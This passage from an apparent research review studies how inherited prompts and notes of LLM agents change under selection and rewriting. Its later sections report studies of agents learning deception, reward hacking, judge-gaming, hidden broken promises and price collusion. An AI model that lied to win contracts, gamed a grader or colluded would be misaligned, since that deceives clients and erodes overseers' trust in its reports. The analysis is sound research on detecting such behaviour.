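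Current agents seem more sensitive to content. In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026), paraphrasing or renaming a skill largely preserved its effect on an agent's accuracy, while replacing its procedure but keeping its name eliminated the largest gains. But in *SkillCenter* (2026), skills that agents retrieved from a library never beat a placebo of three irrelevant skills of the same length. Even a skill chosen to fit the task made a decisive difference only when the agent lacked the knowledge it contained.

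A text can also change behavior without changing results. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that coding agents tend to follow the instructions in files like AGENTS.md, which raises their costs but doesn't significantly improve their accuracy. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about correctness from 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, and ruled out effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. If payoffs depend only on correct code, selection will barely act on such instructions even though agents follow them.

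### Deleting notes from an agent's memory

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about inherited clauses. In the study, 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 explored a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. The program cleared each agent's context every hour, so only written files carried knowledge forward. The researchers then erased every mention of one technique or belief from a chosen agent's files and compared the edited agent with an intact copy in five one-hour runs on each of four tasks.

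Cloos and colleagues erased one agent's note that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks. The agent then built two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other three tasks did not change. Another agent had falsely recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. Erasing this belief improved its tallest tower. When a technique for throwing blocks in mid-jump was erased from a third agent's text, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto a high platform. But in a different task it got more objects onto the same platform, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand.

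A note can thus help on one task and hurt on another, and a successful agent can carry notes that hold it back. An operator who copied any of these agents' files because of a high score would have passed on the helpful and harmful notes together. However, the method has limited statistical power and would miss modest effects. With five runs of each version, the test Cloos and colleagues used can't give a *p*-value below 0.008, even if every run of one version beats every run of the other.

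### A clause-by-clause test

The same method works on the tenth-generation Claude strategy, and the predictions are unusually precise because the strategy specifies numbers. Let *A* be the share the recipient donated last time, and *B* and *C* the two donations before that in the chain. The ordinary rule is to give 0.76*A* + 0.19*B* + 0.05*C* + 19, in percent of the giver's resources, with a minimum of 28 and a maximum of 89. If *A* is below 24, the agent should instead give 47 − (24 − *A*), but at least 25.

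The operator runs the swap test on one clause at a time, showing the same history to fresh agents with and without that clause. The table shows what an agent would do if it followed each version exactly. It leaves out the random adjustment unless that is the clause being tested.

| Clause | History shown | Full text | Clause deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open with 62% | None (first round) | 62 | The base model's own choice |
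| Weight the donations 76%, 19% and 5% | *A* = 30, *B* = *C* = 80 | 61 | 82, if weighted equally |
| Add 19 | All 50 | 69 | 50 |
| Give at most 89 | All 80 | 89 | 99 |
| Give at least 28 | All 0 | 25 or 28 | 25 |
| Special case for *A* below 24 | *A* = 20, *B* = *C* = 80 | 43 | 53 |
| Add 0.8 every 7 rounds | All 50, round 8 | 69.8 | 69 |
| Adjust randomly by up to 2 | All 50, repeated | 67 to 71 | 69 |
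| Add 7 in the final 14% of rounds | All 50, round 12 | 69.8 | 69.8 |

The clause "add 19" is active as written if, when all the visible donations are 50, deleting it cuts the gift from 69 to about 50 without changing the first-round gift. It is inactive if the gift stays near 69, perhaps because the base model would have been that generous anyway. If deleting it also lowers the first-round gift, to which it doesn't apply, the clause is active for another reason. Its words about giving more may be making the agent generous in general.

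Two further versions help separate these cases. In one, the operator replaces the clause with an irrelevant one of the same length, like the placebo in *SkillCenter*. If the gift returns to 69, the agent was responding to something other than the instruction, as with the fillers in the garbled prompts. In the other, the operator changes "19" to "9", and an agent that is doing the sum will give 59.

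For the "final 14%" clause, the prediction is no change. If gifts fall in round 12 but not in round 5, the model is probably treating round 12 as near the end of the game, so the rule does apply. If they fall in every round, the rule is affecting behavior in a way its wording doesn't suggest. Instructions can have such side effects. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write a function that finds the largest item in a list. Two of its five solutions used an explicit loop. When the researchers added an instruction to introduce variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", all five solutions used one, although the instruction didn't mention using loops.

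Some of the clauses conflict, and we can see this from the arithmetic before running any test. Whichever way the model reads the text, one of its two minimums has no effect. The ordinary rule applies only when *A* is at least 24, and it then gives at least 37, so its minimum of 28 never matters there. That minimum could matter only if it also covers the special case, but then the special case's own minimum of 25 has no effect.

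The special case for low donors sometimes raises the gift, even though it looks like a punishment. It lowers the gift from 53 to 43 when the recipient gave 20 and the earlier donors gave 80, but in a stingy population where everyone gave 20, it raises the gift from 39 to 43.

### What a single deletion can miss

Some instructions occur more than once, such as the strategy's upper limit of 89%, which appears in both the main rule and the clause about the final rounds. Deleting only the first mention might not change behavior, even though the limit is active. Deleting the whole clause about the final rounds removes both the second mention and the bonus, so any change in behavior could come from either. The operator should delete the bonus on its own and, to test the limit, delete both mentions, as Cloos and colleagues did with techniques.

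A clause can also be inactive only because of how the other agents behave. Suppose every agent has this strategy and follows it exactly, averaging whichever donations it can see. They give 62% in the first round, 81% in the second and 89% from the third round on, because adding 19 each round takes them to the limit. From then on, the weights make no difference. If "add 19" were deleted from every text, the agents would give 62% for the whole game. The special case never comes up, since nobody gives less than 24%.

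That changes when an agent that gives nothing joins them. Its next partner sees *A* = 0 and, once the others have reached the limit, *B* = *C* = 89. Under the ordinary rule the partner would give it about 40%, and the special case cuts this to 25%. Most of the penalty, from 89% to 40%, therefore comes from the ordinary rule, which contains nothing about punishment. But the special case does have an effect here, and an operator who had tested only a population of cooperators would have removed it as useless.

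Recent experiments on personality confirm that the choice of partners matters. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, gave models scores from 1 to 5 on five personality traits, changed one score at a time, and had the models play the iterated prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies. Setting agreeableness to 1 reduced cooperation to zero in GPT-4o and GPT-5 against every opponent. Most other changes had smaller effects that depended on the opponent. For example, lowering GPT-4o's openness score made a significant difference only against opponents that always defected or chose at random.

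The test should therefore include generous, stingy and mixed histories, followed by complete games in which first one agent and then all of them lack the clause. The complete games also show whether the clause affects payoffs, which matters for the Price equation. A clause can change donations a great deal without changing the payoff of the agent that carries it.

Testing single decisions is cheap. One of Vallinder and Hughes's Claude runs cost $10.21 for 1,440 donations, or about 0.7 cents each. Testing the full text and nine versions with deletions on eight histories, with 50 repeats of each, would take 4,000 donations and cost about $28 at that rate. If an agent's gifts vary by about 5 points between repeats, 50 repeats per version will usually reveal a difference of 3 points on a given history. Detecting the effect of the clause that adds 0.8 points every seven rounds would take around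 600 repeats per version. That clause takes effect at most once in a 12-round game, so few operators will have reason to check it.

Asking the agent which clauses matter would take even less work, but the answers are unreliable. In the example with the variable names, Zeng and colleagues showed Opus 4.7 both prompts and asked whether the added instruction would change its use of loops. It wrongly answered no. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a short misleading statement to a math problem would not change their answer, but it changed in at least nine of ten trials.

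Inactive clauses do no harm in the current game, but they can become active when the game changes. If agents learned that the game lasts 12 rounds, the rule about the final 14% would apply for the first time, in the last round or two. The base model may lean the opposite way from the rule. Sakai and colleagues told their agents that each game had ten rounds, and GPT-5 often cooperated until the last round and then defected. However many generations have inherited the rule, agents with it have never been selected for how they behave when they know the game is about to end.

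## Separating the effect of payoffs from the effect of rewriting

A steady trend in inherited texts may come from a bias in rewriting rather than from payoffs, and Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out for the rise in cooperation they found. The usual control is a second population in which texts are copied and rewritten in the same way but survive at random. Payoffs have no influence on which of these texts spread, so the covariance term of the Price equation averages zero over many runs. Single runs still change by luck, since a small population may happen to keep the descendants of a few unusual founders, but a change that persists in the average of many runs comes from rewriting.

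### Random survival in the arithmetic markets

Pilgrim and colleagues ran this control alongside their two markets. The agents answered the same kind of arithmetic problems but had no balances, so they could not go bankrupt. After each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced each with a rewritten copy of a randomly chosen agent's prompt. Each of the three conditions had ten runs.

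| | Fines for errors | Charges for tokens | Random survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of final agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

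Accuracy rose by 29 points in the control, where nothing rewarded it. The *p*-value for this rise was 0.039 before Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the 12 significance tests they ran, and 0.117 after. They therefore report no significant change. They also say they can't rule out that rewriting is biased toward longer and more accurate work, and ten runs are too few to determine whether it is.

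The possible bias considerably affects how to interpret the two markets. Compared with the first round, accuracy rose by 57 points with fines and fell by 27 with token charges, so fines had about twice the effect. Compared with the control's final round, accuracy was 27 points higher with fines and 57 points lower with token charges, so token charges had about twice the effect. If the control's rise was real, selection in the token market had to overcome a tendency toward greater accuracy.

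The control may also overstate the effect of rewriting in the market with fines. With two replacements a round, the average agent at the end of the control was about 2.4 rewrites away from its founder. The market with fines had fewer than half as many replacements, which suggests an average of roughly one rewrite. If each rewrite adds the same accuracy, rewriting would explain about 11 of the 57 points there, instead of 29.

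Final accuracy differed significantly from the control in both markets, and so did token use in the market that charged for tokens. In the market with fines, answers were longer than in the control (443 tokens against 383), but not significantly. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute the other three changes to selection and leave open whether it caused the longer answers.

The control also gives a baseline for the loss of lineages. Random survival alone eliminated about two-thirds of the founding lineages, so losing most of them is not by itself evidence of selection. In eight of the token market's ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control despite almost the same number of replacements. Part of this difference would arise even if earnings were pure luck, because the markets took parents only from the five most profitable agents,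 while the control took them from the whole population. A closer control would keep the bankruptcies and the top-five rule but credit each agent with the earnings of another agent chosen at random.

### Readable prompts with an unstated cost

The evolved prompts were easy to read, and the fragments that Pilgrim and colleagues quote match the agents' behavior. Prompts in the market with fines included "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". Those in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Nobody wrote these instructions with the payment rules in mind, and the model that rewrote the prompts was never given those rules. Successors inherited only the prompt, so selection could change their behavior only through its text. In this case, someone who read the prompts could have predicted which agents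 would show their work.

It would have been harder to tell that the silent agents would be wrong nine times out of ten. None of the quoted fragments from the token market mentions mistakes or instructs the agent to care less about accuracy, and one reads "You exist only to compute and submit". The loss of accuracy came from the base model, because the experimenters had switched off its extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before replying. An agent that wrote no steps therefore had to multiply five-digit numbers without any working. The correlation of 0.82 between accuracy and token use reflects this. With a calculator, the same prompts might not have reduced the agents' accuracy at all.

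An operator therefore has to run such a text on the model that will receive it to find out what it will do. The quoted fragments are a selection, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't report how many of the prompts from the token market mention accuracy, but they have released all the evolved prompts, so readers can count the mentions themselves.

### Why repeated relearning drifts toward expectations

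Linguists faced the same problem in explaining why languages share so many features. Those features might have made their speakers more successful, or learners might reshape any language in similar ways. Iterated learning is a model of the second process in which each learner infers a rule from the previous learner's examples and then produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up.

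Their learners start with a prior, which is the probability they give each possible rule before seeing any examples. They update it by Bayes' rule, then pick a rule at random using the updated probabilities. Suppose agents learn a strategy from watching one donation, and the only strategies are generous and strict. The prior is 60% for generous and 40% for strict, and a donation reveals the giver's true strategy 90% of the time. After a generous-looking donation, a learner is 93% sure that the giver is generous (0.54 / 0.58). After a strict-looking one, the learner still gives a 14% chance that the giver is generous (0.06 / 0.42).

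It follows that the successor of a strict agent turns out generous 22.2% of the time, while the successor of a generous agent turns out strict 14.8% of the time. With two strategies, the long-run share of generous agents depends only on these two rates:

share generous = (strict to generous) / (strict to generous + generous to strict) = 0.222 / 0.370 = 0.6

This 60% is the learners' prior. The starting strategy doesn't affect where the chain settles, and only about 1% of that strategy's effect remains after ten generations. If each learner saw more donations, the chain would still reach 60%, but more slowly. Griffiths and Kalish prove that chains converge to the prior for any number of rules. This happens because every learner applies the prior again, while only the first learner sees the original examples. The exceptions are chains that can get stuck, for instance because learners always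 copy a certain rule perfectly.

The result changes if learners always choose the most probable rule instead of picking at random. In the example, such learners would adopt the strategy suggested by the donation they saw, and the chain would settle at 50%. If donations revealed the strategy only 55% of the time, the prior would outweigh even a strict-looking donation, so every learner would choose generosity and a mild 60% expectation would make the population 100% generous. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* similarly concludes that a weak learning bias may be enough to make a feature universal or nearly universal in human languages. An operator therefore can't infer from a uniform population that the model's preference is strong. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) separates random from deterministic choice in language models for this reason, since the end of a chain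 reveals the prior only if the model chooses at random.

Experiments with people agree with the theory fairly well. In *Iterated Learning* (2007), chains of people learned mathematical relationships from one another's answers. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the chains converged on straight, rising lines within one to four generations, whatever relationship they started from. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (2013), Xu, Dowman and Griffiths ran 30 chains in which each person learned made-up color words from a few examples and then labeled 330 colors for the next person. Over 13 generations, random divisions of the colors came to resemble those in a survey of 110 languages. Participants could not choose whom to learn from, so selection played no part.

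Xu and colleagues also point out that a large population in which every variant has equal success ends up with the same mix of variants as a single long chain of rewrites. An operator can therefore run chains, which need only one rewrite per generation, to get a first estimate of the mix that rewriting alone produces before running a whole control population.

### Chains of language models

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied the procedure to GPT-4. In one task, the model was given the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. A program then generated ten new flips from that estimate for the next step. The chains began at 30%, 50% or 70% heads, and after 12 steps most estimates were close to 0% or 100%, much as in earlier experiments with people. If successors learn a strategy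 from examples of play, a mixed strategy like "cooperate 60% of the time" might likewise move toward always or never cooperating.

Rewriting a prompt is a different task, because the model sees the whole text and could copy it exactly. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied rewriting without assuming that models have priors. They gave 20 human-written texts to six models and ran five chains of 50 steps for each text and each of three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They measured whether texts that started out different became alike.

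Their measure fits a straight line through the starting and final values of a property, such as how positive a text is:

final value = *I* + *s* × starting value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeated chains approach a fixed value, the attractor, equal to *I* / (1 − *s*). Its strength is 1 − *s*. For example, if texts that start at 0 end at 0.3 and texts that start at 1 end at 0.7, then *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4, so the attractor is 0.5 and its strength is 0.6.

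Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Attraction was weakest when models had to keep the meaning and strongest when they could continue the text freely. It was stronger for toxicity, which fell to nearly zero, than for length, difficulty or positivity. Some biases differed in direction between models. On average, GPT-3.5 shortened texts, while GPT-4o mini lengthened them. The effect of one step did not reliably predict the effect of fifty. For example, Mistral 7B produced less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B at first, but the order had reversed after nine generations.

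These are old models. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains on the newer Gemini 3.0 Flash, with 100 steps and 100 repetitions. At each step, the model had to share "the important parts" of a message with the next agent. A 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words and kept 34% of the 26 tracked details. The city's name always survived, but half of the hedges were gone after one step. In another experiment, ten versions of a text ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, and all of them converged on moderate confidence, about 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. In a third experiment, the share of instructional language in a neutral text about data privacy rose from 1.1% to 3.1%.

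Asking for the important parts encourages the model to shorten the text, so the loss of detail isn't purely the model's own tendency. The order in which details vanish is still a concern for inherited strategies, because their conditions often look like hedges. "Usually match your partner, unless funds are low" could easily become "match your partner". Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, so an experiment with ten or twenty generations would fall entirely within that period.

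Shrinkage also occurs when systems rewrite prompts to improve them. *AnalogAgent* (2026) describes a circuit-design prompt that shrank from 4,100 tokens to 1,400 over 30 iterations and lost much of its evidence from simulations. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) reports sudden collapses, with sharp drops in performance, when a model rewrites all its accumulated instructions at once. Yet the optimizer GEPA made prompts many times longer, as the last section described. Whether prompts shrink or grow evidently depends on the model and the instruction, so an operator has to measure the change for the pair in use.

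Rewriting can also reduce the variety of texts. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models make chains of 300 successive changes to small programs that steer an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid change, whether or not it improved the program, and tried 50 wordings of the instruction. In 87% of the chains, the program took fewer than 20 different structures, or arrangements of loops, conditions and steps, ignoring details. A conventional method that replaces random pieces of the program produced about 143.

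The wording of the request affected variety in ways that would be hard to guess. Asking for "a small mutation" gave an average of 1.7 structures over 300 steps, compared with 140 for "exploratory modifications". Variety also differed between models, from as few as six distinct programs in a chain for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 301 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, though Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each model and wording. Prompts in prose may behave differently from programs in a small artificial language. But if their variety shrinks too, selection will have less effect, because the response to selection is proportional to the variance among texts.

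*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested whether the damage comes from writing a short text or from doing so repeatedly. Agents explored 56 small simulated worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight times and kept its full history. In another, eight agents played once each, and each passed on a note of at most 300 characters, based on the note it had received and its own game. Although 300 characters is enough to state all the rules of any of these worlds, the eighth agent did only about as well as the single agent had after four games.

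In the worlds with the largest losses, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss when the writer of each note could also read the full record of earlier games. Most of the damage therefore came from summarizing summaries. This remedy doesn't directly apply to a population under selection. If the model rewrote every prompt from the founder's original, rewriting biases could not build up, but the improvements that selection had favored could not build up either.

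### When selection and rewriting pull in opposite directions

Attractors also limit what a control population can show. Suppose each rewrite moves a text's stated donation a fifth of the way toward 60, and selection lowers the average by 5 in each generation. If the average starts at 40, selection lowers it to 35 and rewriting returns it to 40. The average then shows no trend, although selection acts in every generation.

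A control population with the same starting texts would rise to 44 after one generation and to about 58 after ten. The difference between the two populations shows that payoffs matter but underestimates how much. After ten generations the difference is 18, although selection has pushed the texts down by a total of 50 and rewriting has pushed them back up by 50. The difference is too small because the control texts approach 60, where the bias fades, while the selected texts stay where the bias is strong.

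An operator who needs the size of each effect should therefore measure the bias on the selected texts themselves. In each generation, the model can rewrite every surviving text several times, and fresh agents can play from the old and new versions. The average change, weighted by how many successors each text leaves, is the transmission term of the Price equation. The operator should measure changes in behavior as well as wording, because a rewrite that looks harmless may alter what agents do.

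The number of runs matters as much as the design. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) studied groups of GPT-4o agents that had to agree on a name and received no payoff for their choice. In groups of eight, "Dog" won some runs and "Cat" won others. In groups of 800, "Cat" won consistently, because a slight preference in the model outweighed the luck of individual exchanges. With twenty agents, luck can easily produce a trend in a single run that looks like selection or bias. A larger population reduces the effect of luck but increases the effect of a weak bias on the outcome, so the experiment still needs a control.

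If a population has stopped changing, the operator can also copy it and make survival random in the copy. In the example, the stated donation would climb from 40 back toward 60, which would show that payoffs had been holding it down. If the average over several copies instead stays at 40, rewriting has no bias at that level, and the population would probably keep its texts even if the payoffs disappeared.

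## Recognizing when payoffs reward misleading statements

The gaps between words and behavior discussed so far have mostly been errors, as when a model misreads a strategy or a rewrite changes it. But a gap can also raise an agent's payoff. If a client, a voter or a grader decides the payoff from the agent's statements, a false claim can earn as much as good work and may take less effort.

Such an agent deals with two kinds of text. Its private text guides it and includes its inherited instructions, notes and plans, which normally only the agent and its operator read. Its public text is what other parties see, such as a sales pitch, a promise or a report. Successors usually inherit the private text, but payoffs depend on the public text. If an agent's private text is "promise whatever the client asks for" and the agent follows it perfectly, comparing its actions with that text will show no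 say-do gap, even though many of its public promises are false.

### When promises win contracts

Suppose two agents bid for each job. In half the jobs both could meet the client's deadline, and in the other half neither could. Honest agents inherit the text "promise only what you can deliver", and promisers inherit "always promise to meet the deadline". The client prefers a bidder that promises to meet the deadline. If the bids are alike, the client tosses a coin. The client also catches each false promise with probability *q* and rejects the bidder that made it.

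| Agent | Opponent | Share of jobs the agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.5 |
| Honest | Promiser | 0.25 + 0.5*q* |
| Promiser | Honest | 0.75 − 0.5*q* |
| Promiser | Promiser | 0.5 − 0.25*q*² |

Without checks, a promiser competing with an honest agent wins three-quarters of the jobs. Both would do the same work at the same speed, so the difference in payoff comes entirely from what they say.

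A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare alternative earns less. Here promising is stable when *q* is below about 41%, and honesty is stable when *q* is above 50%. Between those values each type does better when it is rare, so the population keeps some of both. If clients caught a third of false promises, honest agents would get more work, but promisers would still take over.

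### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, built a market like this from language models. Each of their 50 scenarios combines a client's request with private profiles of two bidders. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. Bidder A would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and Bidder B needs 10 days but would charge at least $6,500, so neither can honestly offer what the client wants.

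In Ying and colleagues' study, six models played bidders and GPT-4o played the client. Some bidders had explicit permission to misrepresent themselves, while others were told only to highlight their strengths. The client saw only the bidders' statements, and one of its criteria was whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements. GPT-4o also audited the statements by comparing them with the bidders' private profiles and counting the false claims. After a session, a bidder learned the result, reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions.

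The table shows two of the models before and after the rewrite. Deception density is the share of an agent's turns that contain a falsehood.

| Model and instruction | Win rate | Sessions with a falsehood | False claims per session | Deception density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, deception allowed | 0.12 to 0.56 | 94% to 98% | 3.88 to 3.82 | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Qwen3-Max, deception not mentioned | 0.08 to 0.44 | 88% to 94% | 3.62 to 3.74 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
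| GPT-5, deception allowed | 0.08 to 0.46 | 98% to 96% | 3.58 to 3.84 | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| GPT-5, deception not mentioned | 0.06 to 0.48 | 94% to 98% | 3.46 to 3.92 | 0.64 to 0.78 |

Win rates and density rose in all six models under both instructions. Ying and colleagues' experiment doesn't show, as they conclude, that deception emerges spontaneously or that it is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Bidders already made false claims in 84–98% of sessions, depending on the model and instruction, before they had revised anything. Each agent revised its instructions only once. Testing for stability would have required filling a population with deceptive bidders, adding a few honest ones and seeing which earned more.

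It also isn't clear that the extra deception won the extra contracts. Without permission to deceive, DeepSeek had the largest rise in deception density (0.40 to 0.60) but the smallest rise in win rate (0.04 to 0.20). Some of the rise in win rates may also come from a change in format or scoring. The "before" figures match the results of a separate test in which each bidder made a single pitch. In that test the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 0.16, although the client had to name a winner, while in the longer debates they add up to 1.

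Using GPT-4o as both client and auditor is a smaller problem. Two people reviewed 50 sessions, agreed with the client's choice in 96% of them, and largely agreed with the auditor about which turns were deceptive. But they chose winners from the same transcripts, so their agreement doesn't show what would happen with a client who could ask for references or inspect earlier work.

### What happened under honesty guidance

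Ying and colleagues then steered the rewriting in ten of the scenarios, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen. They advised some agents not to lie because "being caught will ruin your reputation", and told others that winning mattered more than ethics. A neutral group got no such advice.

With honesty guidance, density fell to about 0.40, which an operator tracking only density would have recorded as an improvement. But the number of false claims per session rose from about 3.7 under neutral revision to between 5.3 and 5.4 for Gemini and Kimi. If the sessions were equally long, each of Gemini's deceptive turns contained about three times as many falsehoods as before. Ying and colleagues define this measure as a count of deceptive claims, yet they take its rise to mean that honest agents need more elaborate rhetoric.

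The guidance also conflicted with the setting. These agents were still allowed to misrepresent themselves, and the client never saw the auditor's findings, so lying could not ruin anyone's reputation.

Ying and colleagues also argue that deceptive strategies transfer better to new situations. They took strategies developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every contract with deception-guided strategies, while Qwen's win rate with an honesty-guided one was 0.67. The difference is three contracts in nine, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

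### Reading the private text

The bidders were fairly open about deception in their private reflections. After neutral revision, Gemini explicitly chose deception in its reflections in 80% of turns, and Qwen did so in 60%. Ying and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether they had been deceptive. Recall, the share of the auditor's findings that the agents admitted, was 1.00 under neutral and honesty guidance but fell under deception guidance to 0.67 for Gemini and 0.70 for Qwen.

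An agent that always admitted deception would also have a recall of 1.00, and it would rarely be wrong when nearly every session contains a falsehood. The drop is still a warning, because agents' explanations of their own behavior are often incomplete even when nobody has encouraged deception. Kimi, for example, described misleading a counterpart as "bluffing", a normal part of bargaining.

An agent's instructions can reveal more than its later account of its behavior. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) applied the GEPA optimizer to three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One task rewarded a chatbot for confirming the delusions of trusting users but not those of skeptical ones. The optimized prompt told the model to sort users into skeptics and believers, then "debunk" the skeptics' suspicions and "validate" the believers'. Across the three tasks,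 prompts that caused frequent exploitation of the reward usually described it in plain English. Models that had learned similar exploits through training mentioned them less consistently in their chains of thought.

Removing the exploitative instructions generally reduced the behavior and improved performance on the real task, although leftover wording sometimes preserved part of the exploit. A base model may also use an exploit that its prompt never mentions. In an early version of one task, the model often skipped the self-criticism that would have lowered its score, so the optimizer didn't need to add an instruction to skip it. The bidders' base models also made false claims before any revision, so successors could still lie even if their inherited instructions never mention lying.

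A prompt can also raise a score without asking for anything that looks dishonest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a rewritten prompt that raised the pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new explanations used the vocabulary the judge favored, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

Private plans can reveal broken promises in advance, though not in every game. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move and then made its actual move. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks were already in the private plan. But when GPT-5.2 played a game in which an agent had to volunteer for a task that reduced its payoff, only 4.5% were, so an operator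 relying on the plans would have missed nearly all the broken promises.

The plans also show whom a broken promise hurts. In a game where diners split the bill equally, Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements by saying it would order an expensive meal and then ordering a cheap one, which raised everyone's payoff. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the same game, but its agents all ordered expensive meals and earned a third less.

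### Prices that rise without a false statement

Payoffs can also favor harmful conduct even when no agent makes a false statement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly innocent phrases in the agents' prompts substantially changed how far prices rose.

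*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested whether optimizing the prompt would add to this. Two GPT-5.2 agents with the same strategic prompt competed as sellers. They could see each other's prices but could not exchange messages. After each round of four simulated markets, another model read the records and rewrote the prompt to increase profit. Tian barred that model from including specific prices or turning the prompt into a secret channel.

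After three rewrites, total profit had not changed significantly. Each seller's profit was closer to what it would have earned if a monopolist had set both prices (*p* = 0.03), which Tian interprets as better coordination. If Tian compared each of the three rewrites with the start, a simple correction for multiple comparisons would raise the *p*-value to about 0.09. Prices were already above the competitive level before the first rewrite, so the result concerns how steadily the agents colluded rather than whether they started colluding.

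The evolved prompts that Tian prints never mention collusion. They advise a seller to "ratchet" its price upward when competitors' prices drift up, to keep a stable discount, and to avoid ties. This is ordinary advice for one seller, but two sellers that follow it can raise prices together. Reading one agent's prompt for signs of dishonesty would not reveal the problem. The operator would have to run the prompt in one seller and then in both, and compare the prices.

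### When training changes the model instead of the text

Payoffs can also shape a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so behavior may change while the inherited text stays the same. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated readers picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

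They report that disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts, an increase of 188.6%. With the same method, Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. In sales, the first method raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its pitches won only 0.08 percentage points more often.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales still increased on average. But election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The commercial benefit carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

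The models had instructions to stay truthful, and an operator who read only those instructions would have had no sign that anything had changed.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) reported a larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small Qwen models to play the prosecutor in historical trials with a fixed list of evidence, and rewarded them for making a skeptical juror more confident of guilt. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also became worse at identifying such claims as false, which makes their private text less useful as a warning.

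Telling the models which strategies were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded during training. In their reasoning, some models recognized a strategy as forbidden just before using it. Penalizing forbidden strategies cut their use by more than half, though the models then became only about a quarter more persuasive during training. The penalties reduced coercive language more than false or distorted claims. Training the models to detect fabrications made them nearly perfect at detection but not more honest.

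### Policies adopted for outsiders

Organizations can also benefit from policies that nobody follows. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that many formal structures reflect society's ideas of what a proper organization should have. Adopting them brings legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival. To protect these benefits, organizations separate their formal structures from daily work and reduce internal control. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling.

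Argyris had explained similar gaps by people's lack of awareness of their own behavior. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the gap persists because outsiders reward the formal structure, so closer inspection could threaten those rewards. Talking About Organizations' *Institutionalized Rules and Formal Structures* lists research questions that the article opened up, including whether organizations that adopt more of these rules are more likely to survive.

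Later research found clear cases of decoupling, such as companies that announced share buybacks and then did not carry them out. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that this was more common where top executives had more power over their boards. Critics have objected that the theory places the source of formal rules outside the organization and leaves unclear what prompts anyone inside to act. Decoupling can also occur without deceit, as when a manager sincerely adopts a policy but lacks the means to carry it out.

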